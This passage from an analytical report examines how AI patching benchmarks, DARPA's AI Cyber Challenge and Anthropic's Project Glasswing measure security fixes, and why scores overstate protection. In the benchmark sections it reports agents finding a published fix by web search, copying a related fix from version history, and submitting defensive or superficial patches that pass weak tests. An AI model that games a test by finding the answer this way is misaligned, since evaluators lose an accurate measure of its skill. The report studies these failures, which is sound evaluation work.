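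CISA expects the deadlines to save work overall because most flaws can wait. According to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026), CISA's Chris Butera said that 1% of the vulnerabilities at one agency would need a fix within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next system update. He did not name the agency, and the proportions may differ at others. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's KEV section, welcomed the clearer rules but was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline today.

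The law firm Wiley calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in an alert republished on Mondaq as *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, and notes that CISA's guidance does not address flaws that have no patch. Deadlines can't make a supplier write those patches, though they can make a manager approve an emergency restart.

### Did earlier deadlines work?

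US agencies have gradually become faster at fixing vulnerabilities since the government began setting deadlines. CISA reports that in 2015, before the first directive, they sometimes took 200 to 300 days. The Stack's *US Agencies given two weeks to patch 100+ exploited vulns* reports that it took two years for all agencies to meet a 45-day deadline. In 2019 CISA set deadlines of 15 days for critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days for high-severity ones, according to slides by Bokan (2022). Those periods ran from first detection, so an agency that was slow to detect a flaw also got a later deadline.

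SecurityWeek reports CISA's own figures for the 2021 KEV directive. The number of KEVs that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% among local governments and critical infrastructure operators, which did not have to follow the directive. Agencies and other participants fixed KEVs an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems.

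The gap between 72% and 31% is the best evidence that the deadlines helped, but it is not conclusive, because federal agencies also got more help from CISA and may have started with larger backlogs that were easier to reduce. The nine-day difference is weaker evidence, since news of real attacks would make many organisations hurry even without an order. Any improvement happened without much enforcement. SecurityWeek's coverage of the new directive notes that the 2021 directive required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise missed deadlines.

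It is too early for compliance figures under the new directive, because agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt its deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, has set the same date for cloud providers to adopt matching rules. CISA is already setting short deadlines in individual cases. On Tuesday 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies had two days left to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites.

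## Reading the score of an AI patching benchmark

AI patching benchmarks test how well a system writes fixes, which is only one stage between the report of a flaw and a protected machine. Their scores can mislead because a benchmark with weak tests may accept a wrong fix. Stricter tests can solve that problem, but readers may still assume that a correct fix protects machines when nobody has installed it.

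### How a benchmark grades a fix

Most benchmarks use flaws whose fixes are already public. The model works through an agent, a program that lets it read and edit files and run commands. The model typically receives the project's code from just before the fix and a description of the flaw, often the original bug report. Some benchmarks also supply the input that triggers the flaw, or instructions for building and testing the program. When the model stops or runs out of turns, a script grades its changes to the code.

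In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) judge a patch by four criteria. The patched program must build. The proof-of-concept input must not trigger the flaw in any of ten runs, since some flaws appear only occasionally. The project's old tests must still pass. The program must also pass the developer's test, which the maintainers added with their own fix to check the intended behaviour near the flaw. The model is not supposed to see that test.

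One of their examples shows why the last test matters. PHP's range() function lists the values between two endpoints, which can be a mixture of numbers and text. In range(9.9, '0'), for example, it treats the text '0' as a number. PHP gives each type of data an internal code, and the flawed version added the two endpoints' codes to check whether both were text. It mistook some mixed pairs for two pieces of text, and PHP crashed when it tried to read the wrong kind of data. The maintainers replaced the addition with a direct check of the types. A more defensive patch would raise an error unless both endpoints were text, so range(9.9, '0') would stop working.

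| Test | What it checks in the PHP example | Maintainers' fix | Defensive patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | PHP still compiles | Pass | Pass |
| Proof of concept | range(9.9, []), where [] is an empty array, no longer causes the crash | Pass | Pass |
| Old tests | PHP's existing tests still pass | Pass | Pass |
| Developer's test | range(9.9, '0') returns the right list of numbers | Pass | Fail |

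The defensive patch stops the crash, but any website that relied on mixed endpoints would start showing errors. Its administrator might well remove the patch, which would bring the vulnerability back.

A benchmark without a developer's test gives both patches full marks. Of the 13 benchmarks and datasets that Le and colleagues surveyed, three (SEC-bench, ARVO and ExtractFix) test patches only against the proof of concept.

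Even a benchmark that runs all four tests grades only the diff. It doesn't cover review and merging, the release of the fixed version, disclosure, adoption by dependent products, or the user's own testing, installation, restart and verification. A benchmark built from old flaws can't measure these stages, because the maintainers released their own fixes long ago and nobody will ship the model's version.

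### Wrong fixes that pass

Le and colleagues collected 112 real flaws from 84 open-source projects written in C, C++, Go or Rust. They gave them to three of Anthropic's Claude models, all running in the same agent. The models received build and test instructions but not the proof of concept.

| Model | Passed proof-of-concept test | Passed old tests | Passed developer's test | Passed proof of concept but failed developer's test |
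|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 |

Opus 4.7 had 11 flaws left to fix when judged by the proof of concept alone, but 44 when judged by the developer's test. The old tests hardly helped to separate good patches from bad ones, since an unpatched program would normally pass them too.

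Some of the 33 patches in the last row may still have protected users from attack. They may have closed the hole but broken something nearby, like the defensive PHP patch, or they may have been correct and failed because the developer's test was too narrow. A test that checks for particular wording in an error message, for example, will reject a correct fix that uses different wording. Le and colleagues accept this, and treat a pass as evidence that a patch fits the maintainers' intentions, not as proof that it is correct. Their sample also favours well-run projects, since they included only flaws whose fix came with a test.

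Human reviewers can settle some of these doubts. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested two patching agents on 63 flaws that organisers had planted in real programs for a US government contest, the AI Cyber Challenge. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, and received the input that triggered each flaw. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but two experts accepted only 33 of these patches. MultiRetrieval, a simpler agent, passed the checks for 57 flaws, and the experts accepted 31 of its patches. Manual review therefore cut Claude Code's score from 84% to 52% and MultiRetrieval's from 90% to 49%.

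Some of the rejected patches fixed the path that led to the crash but left the underlying bug. Others stopped an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions, without correcting the error that caused it. A patch to an image library removed the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and another patch introduced a memory leak. Zhang and colleagues don't give a count for each kind of mistake, so the share of patches that would have left users exposed is unknown.

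Humans write bad fixes too. In the 2002 study by Beattie and colleagues, vendors revised or withdrew 18% of their patches. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "fake fix" for a patch that passes the functional tests but fails the security tests, some of which the programmer can't see. In its pilot, eight PhD students each repaired two programs by hand and two with help from GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model. Two of the 16 manual submissions were fake fixes, and none of the 16 AI-assisted ones were. The pilot is far too small to show that AI help reduces fake fixes, but a benchmark also can't show that AI help increases them if it reports a model's errors without a human comparison.

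### How the set-up changes the score

A model's score also depends on what the prompt includes. When Le and colleagues removed the build and test instructions, Sonnet 4.0's pass rate on the proof-of-concept test fell from 92% to 72% for the C and C++ flaws. For Rust it fell from 84% to 80%, and for Go it rose from 69.4% to 72.6%. Most Go and Rust projects build with a standard command that a model can use without instructions, while C projects use many build systems, and a model that can't build the program can't test its patch. The 20-point drop for C and C++ represents only 5 of 25 flaws in a single run, so chance may explain part of it.

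Showing the model the proof of concept can raise the score more than it improves the patches. For the Go flaws, the proof of concept was a short, readable program. Access to it raised the number of flaws on which Sonnet 4.0 passed the proof-of-concept test from 43 to 59 out of 62, but the number on which it passed the developer's test rose only from 26 to 30. For the C and C++ flaws, the proof of concept was usually a binary file, and access to it made no difference to either result.

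Some benchmark set-ups let the agent find the answer. In one run with web search, the agent found the published fix for a flaw in the Go package xz and followed the same approach. In another, the project's version history contained a fix for a closely related flaw, and the agent copied it almost line for line. Le and colleagues found no benchmark in their survey that blocked the agent's internet access at the network level.

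Faults in the grading can also make a model look worse than it is. One agent wrote a correct fix for Fiber, a web framework, but also added its own tests to the same file that the maintainers' test was supposed to change. The grading script could not merge the two sets of changes, so it recorded a failure. Le and colleagues estimate that such collisions can affect as many as 32% of cases in a full run. They avoid the problem by restoring the original test files before grading.

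### Lower scores in PatchEval and VulnRepairEval

AI systems score much lower on two other benchmarks. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,000 CVEs from 2015 to 2025 in software written in Go, JavaScript and Python. It includes test environments for 230 of them, in which a patch must pass both security and functionality tests. The best of ten language models and three agents repaired 53 flaws, or 23.0%. The systems had only five successes in common, but together they repaired 98 flaws, so running several side by side would have fixed many more than the best one did alone.

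*VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 23 CVEs in Python software. A repair counted only if the original exploit no longer worked. The best model repaired 5 of the 23 (21.7%), and the average was about 7%. With only 23 CVEs, one extra repair raises a model's score by more than four percentage points.

Wang and colleagues call their standard strict because it uses a real exploit, not just an input that crashes the program. But it is looser than Le and colleagues' four tests, since a patch that disabled the vulnerable feature would pass. The scores are low because the task is hard. In the main test, each model saw only the source files that contained the flaw, and it had to find the flaw and return a valid diff without running anything. Most failures happened because the models looked in the wrong place. Letting them work in several rounds with feedback produced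 more usable patches but hardly raised the success rate.

Le and colleagues report higher scores than PatchEval only partly because they tested newer models. Sonnet 4.0, a 2025 model, passed their proof-of-concept test on 77.7% of the flaws. It had a full bug report, build instructions and an agent that could run the program. The difference between the 23% from PatchEval and the 90% for Opus 4.7 therefore doesn't measure a year's progress.

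None of these studies covers the models released in late 2026. Opus 4.7, the newest model they tested, had a pass rate on the developer's test 12.5 points higher than Sonnet 4.5's, so current models may well do better still. Researchers would have to repeat the tests on those models to find out whether the gap between the proof of concept and the developer's test has closed.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

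The AI Cyber Challenge is the largest test so far of systems that find and fix flaws without human help. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on open-source programs such as curl and Wireshark, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models.

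A correct patch earned between 3 and 6 points, depending on how soon the team submitted it. An input that proved a flaw existed earned between 1 and 2 points on the same basis. Teams could also score by judging whether warnings from other tools were genuine, and by correctly linking their findings about the same flaw. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's technical report, gives the formula for each challenge:

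score = accuracy multiplier × (flaws found + patches + warnings judged + findings linked).

*ATLANTIS* reports that the multiplier cut scores significantly for wrong submissions, but figures from Zhang and colleagues suggest a milder penalty. A team lost 6% of its points on a challenge if half its submissions were accurate, and 13% if 40% were. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of accurate submissions. A maintainer who had to reject half the patches they received would probably lose far more than 6% of their working time, so the score understates the burden of bad patches on a real project.

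The grading was stricter than in most benchmarks. The organisers tested each patch against the triggering inputs from all the teams, and *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that they also checked submitted patches by hand after the contest. Team Atlanta, which won, got 83.8% of its patches right, and Trail of Bits, in second place, got 79.2%. Theori and Fuzzing Brain got 31.7% and 23.3%, mainly because their systems sent bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges. Shellphish got every patch right. It had screened them by running each patched program on varied inputs for five minutes, but its patches may also have been for easier flaws.

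The final ranking reflects more than patching skill. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in the systems' stability. The two runners-up scored little after the middle of the contest, possibly because the Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space. Although several of these researchers belonged to the winning team, they conclude that a system that reliably applied fairly standard techniques could have finished in the top three.

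### Which percentages to use

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). Axios and CyberScoop give 77% and 61%, because DARPA first said there were 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* gives 59% and 43%. The 43% is probably the number of patches with a percentage sign added by mistake.

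DARPA's article also mistakenly describes the 68% in one place as a share of the flaws "identified", but 43 patched out of 54 identified would be 80%. The semifinal figures confirm that DARPA divides by all the flaws. DARPA (2024) reported that teams found 22 flaws and patched 15 of them, and DARPA later gave the patching rate as 25%. That rate matches 15 out of the 59 semifinal challenges listed in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, not 15 out of the 22 flaws found.

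The Trail of Bits slides describe the contest's $152 figure as the cost per successful task, though people often quote it as the price of a fix. A task could be a patch, a triggering input, a judgement on a warning or a set of linked findings. The same slides put total spending on computing and AI models at $359,000, which is about $6,650 for each of the 54 different flaws that the teams patched (43 planted and 11 real). The $6,650 figure includes the cost of finding the flaws and of several teams fixing the same ones, so a single efficient system would cost less to run. It leaves out the cost of building the systems and the time maintainers spend reviewing patches.

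### What happened to the real flaws

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with 6 in C programs and 12 in Java programs. The teams wrote patches for 11 of them, all in Java. The maintainers of one C program found and fixed the flaw themselves during the same period.

Later counts are higher. Zhang and colleagues list 25 real flaws in 10 projects, 12 of them patched. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, reports that the security firm Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues. None of these sources explains the differences, which may come from further checking or from different ways of counting related bugs.

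Ada Logics had to confirm each flaw before anyone contacted the maintainers, to spare them false alarms. The organisers and their partners then wrote to each project privately, with the input that triggered the flaw and advice on a fix. They kept the details secret until the project released a fix or 90 days had passed. This process began shortly after the final in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues described it as still under way in 2026. The 11 patches for real flaws that DARPA announced were therefore patches the systems had written, not necessarily ones that projects had merged or released. One finalist, FuzzingBrain, has since reported that it found 62 flaws after the contest, that maintainers have confirmed 43 of them, and that 36 now have a fix in the original project.

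### Do these scores overstate defensive value?

The argument that they do has five premises:

1. A patching score counts the diffs that pass a set of tests.
2. Some of these diffs leave the flaw open or break the program.
3. A correct diff protects a machine only after maintainers release it and someone installs it.
4. Writing the diff faster does little to shorten those later steps.
5. Attackers can use the flaw in the meantime.

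If all five hold, a system that fixes 90% of the flaws in a benchmark will prevent much less than 90% of the harm those flaws could cause.

Some incorrect patches pass a benchmark's tests, and the number varies by benchmark. Manual review, like DARPA's, catches many of them. Even a correct patch protects a machine only after it is installed there.

Writing fixes faster barely shortens the wait at a company that already has a queue of unused fixes. It shortens the wait more for a hosted service, or when a flaw becomes public before anyone has written a fix, as happened with 40 of the 593 vulnerabilities in the Maven study by Hasan and colleagues. AI systems might also shorten some later stages, such as testing.

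Attackers exploit some flaws within days, but they are known to have exploited only about 1% of recent CVEs. For most flaws, a fix prevents little harm whether it arrives early or late. Benchmarks usually give the same credit for fixing a flaw that attackers will never use as for fixing one like Log4Shell, which widens the gap between score and protection.

Defenders of the benchmarks can reply that a score measures one skill and misleads only people who read it as a measure of protection. If a trial finds that a vaccine prevents 90% of cases among those who receive it, that result is still correct even if half the town goes unvaccinated. Researchers also need to measure efficacy and uptake separately to tell a poor vaccine from a poor vaccination campaign. Similarly, a patching score that depended on hospitals' maintenance schedules would be a bad guide to which model writes better code.

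A broader score can also create bad incentives. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, took points from a team when its service was offline for patching. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) cites one competitor's claim that a team could have finished third by doing nothing.

The reply works well against the complaint that benchmarks ignore deployment, but it does not excuse false passes, because a benchmark that accepts a broken patch mismeasures the skill it is meant to test. The vaccine comparison also has a limit. Multiplying a vaccine's effectiveness by its uptake gives a fair estimate of the people protected, because each person counts once. A benchmark counts flaws, and a single flaw may affect thousands of projects or none. Multiplying a patching score by an average installation rate therefore would not show how many machines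 the fixes protect.

The way people present a score can make it misleading. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reported that the systems in DARPA's final patched flaws in 45 minutes on average. The next paragraph quoted an official from ARPA-H, the US health research agency, saying that these abilities are particularly important in health care, where patching takes 491 days on average. The 45 minutes ended when a system submitted a diff, whereas the 491 days presumably run until someone installs the patch. A reader who sees the two figures together could easily conclude that AI might cut 491 days to 45 minutes.

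Kathleen Fisher, who led the DARPA office behind the contest, called the same 45 minutes "game changing" in a DARPA podcast. She was comparing the systems with a person doing the same work, which is a fair use of the number if that work is writing the patch.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) warns that strong benchmark results do not guarantee reliable performance in practice. This is a good warning about wrong fixes, but a reader could accept it and still assume that a model that reliably writes correct fixes will protect the machines that need them.

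Zhang and colleagues address deployment more directly. They point out that the contest systems ran on large cloud clusters and cost hundreds of dollars per challenge, while many open-source developers need something cheap that runs on one computer. Projects will also need time to fit such systems into how they review and submit patches. DARPA and ARPA-H seem to have recognised this too, since they set aside another $1.4 million in prizes for teams that get their technology into software used in critical infrastructure.

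## Checking what became of AI-found flaws and AI-written fixes

A benchmark ends when a script accepts the diff. In a real project, maintainers may still reject the fix, leave it in a queue, or release it to users who never install it.

A researcher can take a dated batch, such as every flaw an AI company reported in May, and count how many have reached each stage by a later date. The stages are candidate flaw, confirmed flaw, report to the maintainers, merged fix, fixed release, advisory and installation. Each percentage needs a stated denominator. Suppose an AI system flags 1,000 possible flaws. Reviewers check 200 and confirm 180, the company reports 100, and maintainers fix 40. The repair rate is 4% of candidates, 22% of confirmed flaws or 40% of reports. Only the 40% describes the maintainers' response, because nobody had told them about the other flaws.

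### Two accounts of Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software before attackers with similar AI models could. It gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes running totals for that work.

Two accounts of the 22 May results seem to conflict. Aspen Digital, a technology policy group, lists 23,019 vulnerabilities, 1,587 of them valid and serious, with about 530 reported and 75 patched. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*, which describes an analysis by the security company Tuskira, gives 1,596 reported and about 6% patched.

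Most of the difference comes from severity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the 530 and 75 cover only flaws rated high or critical, while the 1,596 covers every severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Anthropic's totals for the same day, including 97 patched flaws. The last column below gives the latest count, from Anthropic (2026).

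| | High or critical, 22 May | All severities, 22 May | All severities, 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 14.2% | 6.1% | 12.4% |

Maintainers had patched 22, or 2%, of the 1,066 less serious flaws (the second column minus the first). They were probably dealing with the worst flaws first. The split by severity is approximate, because Anthropic used the model's own rating where nobody else had assessed the flaw.

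Both accounts also contain a mistake. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the candidates that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 were real but confirmed only 1,094 as high or critical. Help Net Security reports that outside firms checked the 1,596 flaws before maintainers received them. But Anthropic sent 1,129 of them without that check, at the maintainers' request, so only 467 were checked first.

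### How much of the low rate was timing

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it suspicious that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Timing explains part of the low rate. A flaw reported last week is like a censored case in a patching study, because maintainers have had little time to fix it. Suppose a company sends 100 reports at the start of each month and maintainers fix every flaw after 90 days. Midway through the fourth month, they have fixed 100 of the 400 flaws, or 25%, though they will eventually fix them all.

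Anthropic made the same point in May, when most reports were well within the 90 days it then gave maintainers before publishing a flaw. It also said it was probably missing some fixes released without an advisory. It reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only flaws that already had a patch.

The November count shows that timing was only part of the explanation. By then every report in the May batch was at least 164 days old. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in that batch, they would cover only 39% of its 1,596 reports. Some of the other 61% were probably false alarms, duplicates or silently fixed flaws, but many maintainers had clearly needed more than 90 days.

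Anthropic could give a much better answer by publishing the share of each month's reports that were patched within 30, 90 and 180 days. The overall rate of 12.4% mixes flaws reported in spring with flaws reported in late October. It also depends on how reports are counted. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company stopped counting many duplicate reports in November, which raises the rate without any new fix.

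### 629 fixes or 217?

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings and calls this a "staggering failure". The same figure for fixes appears in press coverage, including Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

Dividing by all 37,966 findings makes the maintainers look far slower than they were, because about 33,000 of those findings were candidates that Anthropic had not reported to any maintainer. The unreported candidates show a separate weakness in the project, a backlog in checking and reporting.

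The count of 217 fixes is probably too low. It comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, while the dashboard shows 629 patched flaws for the same date. Anthropic names the project and the flaw in the ledger only after the disclosure period has ended, which may explain some of the gap. VulnCheck also found 442 published CVEs attributable to Anthropic, more than twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Projects usually have a fix by the time a CVE appears, so VulnCheck's count fits the dashboard's figure better.

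In the ledger, Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that matches another of its own. Duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, and VulnCheck takes the rise as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. That conclusion is also doubtful, because Anthropic counts a finding that matches an already known flaw as "withdrawn" instead. There were 419 withdrawals, for various reasons.

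Other researchers sometimes fix a flaw before Anthropic reports it. In June VulnCheck pointed out that several patches in the ledger seemed to predate Anthropic's report, and that another company, AISLE, had already supplied a fix for one flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Anthropic's current definition should exclude such cases, because a patch counts only if it landed after the report was sent. However, "landed" could mean either merged or released. The dashboard describes these fixes as released and warns that users may not have installed them widely.

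Attackers are known to have exploited only 2 of the 442 CVEs, and VulnCheck argues that this undermines Anthropic's warnings about the danger. The low count is weak evidence either way, because few CVEs of any kind are known to be exploited, and finding flaws before attackers do is meant to prevent exploitation.

To let outsiders check its claims later, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description, for each finding in the ledger. Once it releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This partly addresses Schneier's complaint, but a matching hash can't show that a flaw was serious or that a fix reached anyone.

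### How many reports maintainers can handle

By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. For those projects, finding flaws faster would mainly have added to the backlog of unpatched flaws.

A project that can fix five flaws a week but receives 20 reports a week will have fixed 50 of 200, or 25%, after ten weeks. The share will stay at 25% as long as reports keep arriving at that rate. If every fix took 90 days instead, the share would keep rising. Comparing monthly batches of reports would show whether the cause is overload or a fixed delay, because an overloaded project takes longer to fix each batch than the one before.

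Tuskira found that the median time to acknowledge a report was about five hours. By November, maintainers had acknowledged 71% of the reports but patched only 12%, so most of the delay came after someone had seen the report.

AI-written diffs could help at this stage, since the maintainers said they needed time to design patches. Anthropic's policy is to include a candidate patch when its tools produce one. But a maintainer still has to review it, because a patch can pass every automatic check and still be wrong, as Zhang and colleagues found. If checking a patch takes almost as long as writing one, a draft saves little time.

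Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations and a new fund with $35 million in Claude credits. The credits can pay for tests and draft patches, but only the donations can pay people for the time they spend reviewing them.

Unchecked reports move more work to maintainers, who have to read even the ones they reject. In October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which sends findings, unchecked by a human, to projects that ask for them. VulnCheck reports that curl's maintainers had published 34 of these. They had decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed 6 as low severity and not yet assessed 9. They had therefore confirmed 24% of the 25 they had assessed, compared with 94.2% for the Glasswing findings that security firms reviewed. The firms use a looser standard,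 because they count a bug as real even if the maintainers consider it outside the attacks their software should resist, and the curl figures come from a single project.

### Shorter deadlines

Anthropic has since decided to give maintainers less time. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of publishing high- and critical-severity flaws 30 days after reporting them and the rest after 45 days, or earlier if a patch comes out. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days.

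Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* explains that the deadline was shortened because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so keeping it secret for 90 days protects users less than it used to. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will move to 30 days in January 2028. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, fears that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up".

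Who is right depends largely on how often attackers would find the same flaw during the extra 60 days. If such rediscovery is rare, early publication mostly hurts people who use software from overloaded projects, but if it is common, waiting leaves users exposed to an attack they haven't been warned about. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is becoming more common. Measuring how often it happens would do more to settle the argument than either side's predictions. Anthropic has also given maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day deadline, which is further evidence of a backlog.

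Under the new policy, Anthropic will also generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, which gives users some time to install it. The wait is short compared with the median lag of 85.6 days in the Maven study by Hasan and colleagues.

### Traces of AI in GitHub's security advisories

Glasswing's totals show what happened to flaws that an AI system found, but not who wrote the fixes. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for AI-written fixes in GitHub's advisory database. They collected 35,774 GitHub-reviewed advisories, searched the histories of 7,643 related projects for signs of AI coding agents, and kept the advisories that cited a code change with such a sign.

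The best evidence was a message crediting an AI tool, often as co-author, or an author name belonging to a known AI account. The researchers also counted changes that added an instruction or configuration file for an AI agent, but as weaker evidence, because these show only that the project was setting up a tool. They manually removed 29 advisories in which "Devin" was a human contributor rather than the AI agent of that name.

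That left 469 advisories, 448 of them with a direct credit. Claude appeared in 306, though this may partly reflect how consistently each tool adds its name to its work. AI-associated advisories made up 1.0% of the total in 2025 and 4.1% in the first nine months of 2026, and the monthly share ranged from 6.4% to 9.9% from July to September. The true share could be higher, because developers need not declare AI help and a credit can disappear when a project combines several changes into one. But some of the cited changes may be tests or backports rather than the original fix.

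About half of the flaws were rated high or critical, a share similar to that in other advisories from those months, so developers were using AI to fix serious flaws as well as minor ones.

The researchers also measured the review time for GitHub's advisories, which is separate from the time maintainers spend reviewing code. GitHub checks which packages and versions are affected, and Dependabot's alerts are based on the result. The table shows the number of days from the advisory's first publication, either on the project's own GitHub page or in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), to the end of GitHub's review.

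| | AI-associated advisories | Others from the same months | July 2022 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, both routes | 21.95 days | 19.45 days | 35.23 days |
| Median, published first by the project | 7.4 days | 6.0 days | 0.4 days |
| Median, published first in the NVD | 12.0 days | 7.4 days | 1.1 days |

AI-associated advisories took slightly longer to review than others from the same months, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. GitHub reviewed them 13 days faster than advisories from earlier years by the mean but many times slower by the median, so either figure alone can mislead. In the earlier period, GitHub reviewed most advisories within about a day of the project publishing them. A minority from the NVD waited far longer, with 5% taking more than 338 days, and these pulled up the mean.

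GitHub reviewed advisories more slowly in 2026 because its queue grew. By 23 September it had 10,492 reviewed advisories from that year, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the three previous years. Until about April it reviewed advisories almost as soon as they appeared. From May it fell behind and worked through them, including AI-associated ones, roughly in order of publication. A project that relies on Dependabot's security alerts could learn of a fix weeks late, even if someone wrote it quickly.

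Segal and colleagues can't show how often maintainers accept AI-written fixes, because a rejected patch never leads to an advisory that cites it. They also didn't measure how long the fixes took to write or merge. Their data cover published fixes and advisories, but not whether or when anyone installed the fixes.

### CodeMender and OpenAI's agent

In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an AI agent that finds and repairs security flaws. The company reported that 72 of the agent's fixes had gone into open-source projects over six months. This is better evidence than a benchmark score because the fixes entered real projects. Calculating an acceptance rate would also require the number of fixes submitted, and measuring how far the fixes protected users would require release dates and installation data.

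OpenAI built Daybreak on its security agent, Codex Security, and presents it as a way to check fixes and get from discovery to repair faster. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* describes Daybreak as OpenAI's version of Glasswing. An outsider would need a dated list of accepted fixes to test OpenAI's claim. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves disclosure deadlines open by default, so such a list could be slow to appear. Open deadlines spare maintainers some pressure but may keep unfixed flaws out of public view for longer.

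### Firefox and other software that its owners repair

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed many more AI-found flaws at once than most open-source projects could. According to Anthropic's update of 22 May, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Together, 680 open-source projects had 629 patches by November.

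Anthropic reports that, in the earlier work, Opus 4.6 took 20 minutes to find a memory flaw in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the flaw and sent Mozilla a report with a patch Claude had written. Mozilla could then decide whether to use the patch and when to release it through Firefox's automatic updates.

The 271 figure is a count of fixes, not protected users. To measure deployment, Mozilla would need the share of active browsers running version 150 on each day after its release. To calculate a repair rate, it would need the number of flaws found but not yet fixed.

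Businesses that repair their own code have a similar advantage. Anthropic reports that customers of Claude Security, its scanning and patching tool, used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It says they were fast mainly because they didn't have to go through volunteer maintainers and coordinated disclosure. Some of the fixes may be trivial, and the total doesn't show how many had reached live systems.

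Mozilla may not be typical of Glasswing's partners either. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That figure covers only discoveries, so it doesn't show whether the other partners repaired their software as quickly as Mozilla did.

### From the merged fix to the machine

Even Mozilla can't deliver fixes directly to everyone who uses its code. Anthropic's ledger includes a flaw in NSS, Mozilla's encryption library, which programs other than Firefox also use. Firefox users can get the fix with a browser update, but users of the other programs must wait for someone to update those programs.

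The wait could be much longer for wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would let an attacker forge certificates and impersonate a bank's website. The maintainers have patched the library, so the dashboard can count the flaw as repaired, but each device still needs an update from its manufacturer.

Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between the private report of a flaw and the deployment of its fix in a company. It added up the likely length of each stage rather than tracking particular machines. Researchers could get better evidence for flaws with public CVE numbers by asking a company such as Qualys to draw survival curves for the Glasswing CVEs that have a dated fixed release. For devices that scanners can't inspect, they would need records from the manufacturers.

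## Calculating a score that counts deployment

A patching benchmark counts correct diffs. To estimate how well those diffs would protect people, an analyst can calculate exposure, the average number of days an affected machine spends unpatched while a working exploit exists. A system's deployment-adjusted score is the share of exposure that its fixes remove.

### The formula

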